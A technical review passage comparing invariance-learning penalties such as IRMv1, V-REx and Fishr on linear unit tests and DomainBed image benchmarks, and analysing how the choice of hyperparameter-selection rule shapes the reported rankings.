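*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) proposed three small linear problems that each isolate a different difficulty. Each has five invariant and five spurious features, and by default three environments with 10,000 examples each. In the test data, the spurious features are shuffled among the examples, so relying on them no longer helps. An "oracle" trained by ERM on data shuffled the same way shows what error is achievable. Each problem also has a scrambled version, which rotates the inputs so that every observed variable mixes invariant and spurious features.

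For each method, Aubin and colleagues tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The validation data still contain the spurious correlations, so this rule tends to favour settings that exploit them. This protocol is harsher than tuning on the test environment, but closer to what a user could do.

A later run of the tests used ten repetitions instead of 50 and added IRMv2, which penalises excess risk, and IRMv1A, which reweights the IRMv1 penalty. The table gives its results as mean squared errors for Example 1 and misclassification rates for the others. E0, E1 and E2 are the three environments.

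| Test | ERM | IGA | AND-mask | IRMv1 | IRMv1A | IRMv2 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, E0 | 1.52 | 6.61 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Example 1, E1 | 14.1 | 21.6 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| Example 1, E2 | 24.0 | 33.4 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 20.0 |
| Example 2, E0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Example 2, E1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
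| Example 2, E2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Example 3, average | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Example 3 scrambled, average | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

#### Example 1: causes and effects

The first problem is a regression close to the running example. The spread of the causes and the label noise rise together, while the noise in the effects stays at 1, so the problem combines an input shift with a label-noise shift. Aubin and colleagues list the values 0.1, 1.5 and 2 as variances, but the oracle's errors are proportional to the squares of these values, which suggests that the code treats them as standard deviations.

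IGA does worse than ERM, as expected from the running example. If v and n change together and s stays at 1, the gradients are equal across environments only for X2. Requiring the IRMv1 gradient to be zero leaves only X1 and the zero predictor. In experiments that varied the number of spurious features, Aubin and colleagues found that IGA failed with even one spurious feature.

AND-mask's success depends on where training starts. The mask allows an update only when the environments agree on its direction. The first environment has very little label noise, so its best weight on X2 is only about 0.01. In the running example with these noise levels, small gradient steps from zero stop at a weight of about 0.02 on X2, compared with 0.68 for ERM. This is the edge of the range where the environments disagree and the mask blocks updates, and it happens to be near the right answer. Training that started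 from a large weight on X2 would stop at the other edge.

IRMv2 and IRMv1A almost match the oracle in E0 but are close to ERM in E2. For IRMv1A, a likely reason is that it gives the most weight to E0, the environment whose features vary least.

#### Example 2: cows and camels

In the second problem, the label depends only on the animal, but the animal's features are 100 times smaller than the background's. Across the three environments, the background agrees with the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples, and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of examples. A model that uses only the animal needs very large weights, which Aubin and colleagues consider hard to reach with gradient descent or under most kinds of regularisation.

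A classifier that follows only the background would have errors of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42 on the shuffled test data. ERM, IGA, AND-mask and IRMv1A have exactly these errors. They appear to have learned nothing about the animals.

IRMv2 is the only method that does clearly better, with errors of 0.35 in E1 and 0.23 in E2. It also beats the oracle in these two environments, which should be impossible if the oracle shows the best achievable error. The oracle's errors of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.42 are what one would get by guessing "cow" at random as often as cows occur. The oracle's error was 0.00 in both the original run by Aubin and colleagues and the run by Ahuja and colleagues. The oracle in the later run therefore failed to train and is not a valid reference for judging IRMv2.

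IRMv2's solution is also far from correct. Its error falls as cows become more common, roughly as it would if IRMv2 classified 90% of cows correctly but labelled 60% of camels as cows. In E0, where most animals are camels, IRMv2's error is 0.45, while always answering "camel" would give an error of 0.30.

Even IRMv2's partial success may have little to do with invariance. The method computes its head by solving the least-squares equations exactly, so the small scale of the animal features does not hinder it. An ERM baseline with a head computed in the same way would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the solver, but the comparison does not include one.

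Tuning matters on these tests too. De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo, in *Enhancing Unit-tests for Invariance Discovery*, showed that established algorithms can solve one of the original problems with better hyperparameters. They then proposed a harder set of tests, on which AND-mask, which Parascandolo co-invented, did best.

#### Example 3: a small invariant margin

In the third problem, the invariant features separate the two classes by a small distance that is the same in every environment. The spurious features separate them by a larger distance, in a direction that changes from one environment to the next.

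By Rosenfeld and colleagues' count of the environments IRM needs, three are too few when there are five spurious features. Some combination of the spurious features satisfies even the exact IRM condition and has a lower loss than the invariant features, so a method that fully solved the IRM problem would fail the test.

IRMv1's error of 0.22 in the later run is surprising, because it was 0.49 in the original run and 0.48 in the run by Ahuja and colleagues. In the later run, it rises to 0.44 on the scrambled version. Scrambling rotates the inputs, which does not change the IRMv1 objective for a linear model, since the weights can undo the rotation. The lower error on the unscrambled version must therefore come from how training proceeds. A plausible cause is the optimiser Aubin and colleagues used, Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the original and rotated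 inputs differently. AND-mask is sensitive to rotation by design, because it compares gradient signs one weight at a time. It led the original run with an error of about 0.34, but lost that lead after scrambling.

More environments help, as expected. Aubin and colleagues found that IRMv1 and AND-mask came close to the oracle with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features. Of the two, only IRMv1 still did so on the scrambled version of the task.

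#### Adding the variance penalty

Ahuja and colleagues used these unit tests as the synthetic tasks for testing their penalty on output variance. The earlier results, in which the penalty solved Example 2 with or without IRMv1, are for three environments. The table gives the errors for six environments.

| Test | ERM | Variance penalty | IRMv1 | Both penalties | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
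| Example 1 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 22.2 |
| Example 2 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The errors in Example 1 vary widely between runs, because the extra environments have randomly drawn noise levels that can be very high.

The two penalties succeed on different problems. In Examples 1 and 3, the spurious features carry information about the label that the invariant ones lack, and IRMv1 accounts for most of the improvement. In Example 2, the animal determines the label, and only the variance penalty helps. Unlike weight decay, the variance penalty does not discourage the large weights this problem needs, because it measures the size of the outputs rather than the weights.

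With six environments, adding IRMv1 to the variance penalty raised the error on Example 2 from 0.02 to 0.43, and on the scrambled version from 0.02 to 0.45. In theory, the combination should work whether or not the invariant features determine the label, and Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when one does not know which is the case. These results show that it can lose almost all the benefit of the variance penalty.

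## Comparisons on natural data, and the choice of hyperparameters

With natural data, nobody knows in advance which features are spurious or how well a model could do without them, so researchers train on some environments, test on another and compare accuracies. They also have to choose a penalty weight without knowing the right value, and the results can depend more on how they choose it than on which penalty they use.

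### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and tuning rules. Some did not explain how they chose their hyperparameters, and may have used the test data to do so. The first version of DomainBed covered seven image datasets and nine training methods, including ERM, IRMv1 and CORAL.

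| Dataset | Environments | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% or 10% of images | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Six angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
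| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

Each experiment holds out one environment for testing and trains on the others. DomainBed repeats this for every environment and averages the results. For the five datasets not based on MNIST, training starts from ResNet-50, a large image network already trained on ImageNet. It also uses data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the images, changes their colours and turns some grey.

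Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test environment. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, so their error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

#### Three selection rules

They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- **Training-environment validation** holds back 20% of each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-back data. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
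- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** trains one model per training environment, each time leaving that environment out. It picks the setting with the highest average accuracy on the environments left out, then retrains on all of them.
- **Test-environment validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test environment. It allows one evaluation per setting and no early stopping.

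Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-environment validation a valid way to benchmark, because users would not normally have data from the test environment. They argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem that requires assumptions about that environment, so a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

The table gives average accuracies over all seven datasets, in percent.

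| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave one out | Test-environment validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRMv1 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

None of the other eight methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. IRMv1's small lead with test-environment validation comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets it averaged 1.8 points less than ERM.

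ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspect that this was due to the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They found it hard to improve substantially on ERM on these datasets, but they do not claim that the other methods can never improve on it.

### How selection decides the ranking on Colored MNIST

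A later DomainBed run compared ERM, IRMv1 and IRMv2. The table gives its accuracies on Colored MNIST, in percent.

| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave one out | Test-environment validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.7 | 30.2 | 52.4 |
| IRMv1 | 51.8 | 46.9 | 69.6 |
| IRMv2 | 50.8 | 18.8 | 54.4 |

With training-environment validation, the three methods are within a point of each other. With test-environment validation, IRMv1 leads by more than 15 points.

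Each figure is an average over three choices of test environment, only one of which is difficult. When the test environment is the one with 80% agreement, the training environments have 90% and 10%. Colour then agrees with the label in half of the pooled data, so it does not help predict the label, and ERM learns to use the digit shapes. The same is nearly true when the test environment has 90% agreement. ERM scores about 73% in both cases, close to the 75% maximum set by the label noise.

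The hardest test environment is the one where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, because colour predicts the label well in both training environments. With training-environment validation, the three methods scored 9.8%, 9.9% and 9.8% there, as a classifier that follows colour would. With test-environment validation, ERM scored 12.4%, IRMv1 63.3% and IRMv2 20.9%. IRMv1's 17-point lead over ERM in the average therefore comes almost entirely from its 51-point lead in this environment, the only one that tests for invariance.

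Training-environment validation cannot select an invariant model on this task. A classifier that follows colour correctly labels 85% of the held-out training images, while a perfect digit reader correctly labels 75%. Even if one of the 20 settings produces the perfect digit reader, this selection rule discards it. The near-equal scores are therefore no evidence about the penalties.

Leaving one environment out doesn't help either when there are only two training environments. Each run then trains on a single environment, where no penalty can separate stable features from spurious ones, so the rule chooses the penalty weight from runs in which the penalty could not do this.

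### V-REx, Fishr and the other penalties

Ramé and colleagues published DomainBed results for 18 methods in 2022, under both training-environment and test-environment validation. The table gives percentage accuracy on Colored MNIST and, separately, the average over the five datasets not based on MNIST.

| Method | Colored MNIST, training validation | Colored MNIST, test validation | Other five, training validation | Other five, test validation |
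|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 65.0 |
| IRMv1 | 52.0 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 60.6 |
| V-REx | 51.8 | 67.0 | 61.9 | 62.5 |
| AND-mask | 51.3 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 63.3 |
| Fish | 51.6 | 61.8 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Fishr | 52.0 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 65.7 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 58.6 | 64.6 | 65.6 |

IRMv1 and V-REx score about 10 points higher than ERM on Colored MNIST with test-environment validation, but on the other five datasets they do worse than ERM under both validation rules.

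For V-REx, nearly all of this deficit comes from DomainNet. With training-environment validation, it scored 33.6% there, compared with 40.9% for ERM. On the other four datasets, V-REx averaged 69.0% and ERM 68.9%. The standard error on DomainNet was 2.9 points, which suggests some runs went badly wrong. One possible reason is that quick drawings are harder to classify than photographs. Equal risks would then require a higher loss on the photographs, even if the model used no spurious features.

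#### Fishr's claim

Ramé and colleagues describe Fishr as the only method that does better than ERM on all five of these datasets. This claim rests on test-environment validation. The table gives Fishr's lead over ERM in percentage points.

| Dataset | Test validation | Training validation |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PACS | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| OfficeHome | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.6 | 1.3 |
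| DomainNet | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average of these five | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 11.0 | 0.5 |

The average lead on the five datasets is the same under both rules. Over all seven datasets, Fishr's lead shrinks from 2.1 to 0.5 points with training-environment validation, mainly because its advantage on Colored MNIST disappears. Although its penalty ignores the labels, CORAL then has the best average of the 18 methods, 67.5% against 67.1% for Fishr.

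Leading on all five datasets is limited evidence of a real effect, because a method without one would do so by chance about once in 32 times, and the comparison included 17 methods. However, Fishr's leads on OfficeHome and DomainNet are larger than their standard errors under both rules, so chance is unlikely to explain those two leads.

#### Implementation details

Some of the differences between penalties come from how Ramé and colleagues applied them. In the difficult Colored MNIST environment, with test-environment validation, Fishr scored 34.0% without smoothing the gradient variances and 58.9% with it. V-REx scored 55.2% without smoothing and 59.9% when they smoothed its risks in the same way. V-REx was thus at least as good as Fishr when both penalties were smoothed or neither was. On OfficeHome, Fishr was better than V-REx with or without smoothing.

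The choice of layers also matters, and on OfficeHome with test-environment validation it mattered more than the choice between IGA and Fishr. ERM scored 66.4%. IGA scored 56.9% when it matched the gradients of the whole network, but 67.2% when it matched only those of the head. Fishr, also applied to the head, scored 68.2%, and the two penalties together scored 68.3%.

### Averages from different protocols

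Two papers from 2025 report higher averages than Fishr's 70.8%, but neither figure is enough to rank the methods.

Do and colleagues report 71.7% for Pareto optimal gradient matching, using the same seven datasets and test-environment validation. Their figures for ERM, V-REx and Fishr match those of Ramé and colleagues exactly, including the standard errors, so they appear to have copied the earlier results rather than rerun the methods. Their method beats ERM by an average of 2.6 points on the five datasets not based on MNIST, and by as much as 4.4 on VLCS. Fishr's lead over ERM is much smaller.

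Their results with training-environment validation are less impressive. They report them only for experiments that fix one hyperparameter at a time, with averages from 64.6% to 66.9%. ERM averaged 66.6% with the same validation method in the 2022 comparison. A full hyperparameter search might do better, but these figures give little reason to expect a clear lead over ERM when hyperparameters are chosen without test data.

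Do and colleagues also combined their method with SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps. This raised accuracy on PACS from 88.4% to 91.2%, a gain of 2.8 points, compared with the 1.7 points that gradient matching had added to ERM.

Chen and colleagues report an average of 71.5% for closed-form moment alignment, 71.2% for Fishr and 69.2% for ERM, also with test-environment validation. Their average covers only five datasets, leaving out OfficeHome and DomainNet, and they used a small vision transformer instead of ResNet-50. The 71.5% therefore cannot be compared directly with the 2022 Fishr result, which it exceeds, or the Pareto gradient matching result, which it nearly equals. On the same five datasets, Fishr with ResNet-50 had averaged 77.1%.

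Comparisons within Chen and colleagues' own table are sound, since all four methods used the same network. On VLCS, PACS and Terra Incognita, moment alignment averaged 1.3 points more than ERM and Fishr 0.9 more, while CORAL averaged 1.3 less. Fishr's lead over ERM is close to its lead with ResNet-50, but CORAL, which did well with ResNet-50, does worse than ERM here. Chen and colleagues present the experiments as support for their theory and do not claim to surpass existing methods.

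### Linear probes on images and text

Chen and colleagues also ran tests in which a pretrained network supplied fixed features and they trained only a linear head. The three datasets each contain a known spurious cue:

- In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the background usually matches the type of bird.
- In CelebA, the task is to predict hair colour, which is correlated with the person's sex.
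- In MultiNLI, a language task, the model decides how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions.

Before training the heads, they transformed the features with an algorithm that searches for an invariant subspace. Their theorem assumes that one head is optimal in every environment, and the transformation is meant to make this true. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the worst-performing group, averaged over five runs. A group is a combination of label and cue, such as water birds on land.

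| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.6 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| CORAL | 84.9 | 73.0 | 68.7 |
| Fishr | 86.1 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Moment alignment | 86.2 | 74.2 | 69.7 |

CORAL's penalty depends only on the features, which are fixed here, so training the head can't change it. CORAL should therefore in principle give the same results as ERM. The gap of 0.8 points between them on CelebA indicates how much tuning and chance can contribute to these figures.

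Fishr's results vary much more than that. It gained 2.7 points over ERM on MultiNLI and lost 2.6 on CelebA, where its average accuracy over all examples also fell by 4.8 points. Moment alignment outperformed ERM by 0.9 to 1.9 points on all three datasets, although its gain on MultiNLI is no larger than the uncertainty in the difference. These gains are in addition to whatever the transformation had already achieved, so they may understate what the penalties could do with untreated features.

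### Why the gains are small

One explanation is that most of these benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift the penalties target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment clearly changes how images relate to labels. In the others, the images change but the way they are labelled doesn't, so a dog is labelled as a dog in both photographs and sketches. This is covariate shift, like the input shift in the running example, where IRMv1, V-REx and IGA all lead to the same predictor as ERM, so the theory gives little reason to expect an improvement.

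However, spurious features can still occur under covariate shift. A particular background may usually appear with deer at one wildlife camera and with coyotes at another, even though the correct label for each photograph never changes. The penalties should therefore be better suited to Terra Incognita than to PACS. With training-environment validation, IRMv1 scored 47.6% on Terra Incognita, Fishr 47.4%, V-REx 46.4% and ERM 46.1%. The standard errors range from 0.6 to 1.8 points, so these results are compatible with a small benefit or none.

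Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether the tasks are realistic. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons would probably label a few cartoons instead of training only on other kinds of picture. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving data from different cities as better tests.

Another possible cause is the small number of environments. VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita each provide only three training environments, and DomainNet provides five. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can need more environments than there are spurious features, and photographs probably contain far more than five. Having too few environments could explain why the penalties fail to remove spurious features, but not why some penalties do worse than ERM. DomainNet has the most training environments, yet IRMv1 and V-REx fall furthest below ERM there.

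Pretraining and augmentation may also reduce the benefit of a penalty. A network trained on ImageNet has features for the shapes of many objects, and the head can rely on them from the start. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. If training randomly changes the colours of images, colour becomes a less reliable cue and the network learns to depend on it less. Augmentation can therefore remove a spurious feature without any information about environments, provided that the user guesses correctly which feature to disturb.

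The choice of network affects accuracy far more than the penalty does. On Terra Incognita with test-environment validation, ERM scored 53.0% with ResNet-50 and 36.5% with the small vision transformer, while no penalty in either comparison gained more than 2 points. Pretraining still leaves some room for improvement, since moment alignment gained almost 2 points on CelebA in the linear probes, which use fixed, pretrained features. None of these comparisons measures the effect of pretraining directly, which would require training the same network with and without it.

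The selection rule explains the results on Colored MNIST but not those on the other datasets. If training-environment validation obscured a large benefit, it should appear under test-environment validation. But Fishr's average lead over ERM is 0.7 points under both rules, and IRMv1 and V-REx remain behind ERM even when the hyperparameter search can use test data.

### The case for using test data

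Ramé and colleagues defend test-environment validation with three arguments:

1. When spurious features predict the label better than causal ones in training, training-environment validation prefers the model that uses them, so learning the causal relationship brings no reward.
2. Models with equal accuracy on the training environments can behave very differently elsewhere. Accuracy there can't separate them, and choosing by it tends to favour a low penalty weight.
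3. A real user would label some examples from the new environment before deploying a model, if only to check that it works.

They add that the right amount of invariance depends on the test environment. If the unstable correlations still hold there, validating on the test environment can lead to a small penalty weight, which makes Fishr behave like ERM. If the correlations are harmful, it can lead to a large one.

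The calculation for Colored MNIST supports the first argument. The strength of the third depends on the number of labels. In the difficult Colored MNIST environment, a perfect digit classifier gets about 15 of 20 images right and a colour classifier about 2, so 20 labelled images are enough to choose between them. Choosing between similar models takes far more labels. A PACS environment has about 2,500 images on average, of which DomainBed uses 500 for validation. An accuracy of 87% measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, several times Fishr's lead on PACS. A small labelled sample can therefore show that a model relies on a reversed correlation, but not which of two good penalties is better.

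A user with labels from the new environment could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise this objection, so they limit the number of evaluations and ask researchers to state clearly when they have used test data. A fair comparison would then have to include ERM trained or fine-tuned on the same labelled examples, but none of these DomainBed comparisons includes it.

Other selection rules avoid test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a proposal by Krueger and colleagues to choose hyperparameters that work well across all the environments of a different dataset, which helps only if the two datasets are related. Another is to choose the model with the lowest training objective, including the penalty. This rule can't be used to choose the penalty weight, because a weight of zero always allows the lowest objective.

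Ramé and colleagues suggest calibration in the training environments as a criterion for future benchmarks. On Colored MNIST, this criterion would favour a model that reads the digit over one that relies on colour, even though the digit model is less accurate in training. This fits the strong link that Wald and colleagues found between calibration error and test accuracy on that dataset. Ramé and colleagues report no results for the criterion on DomainBed's other datasets, where models differ much less.
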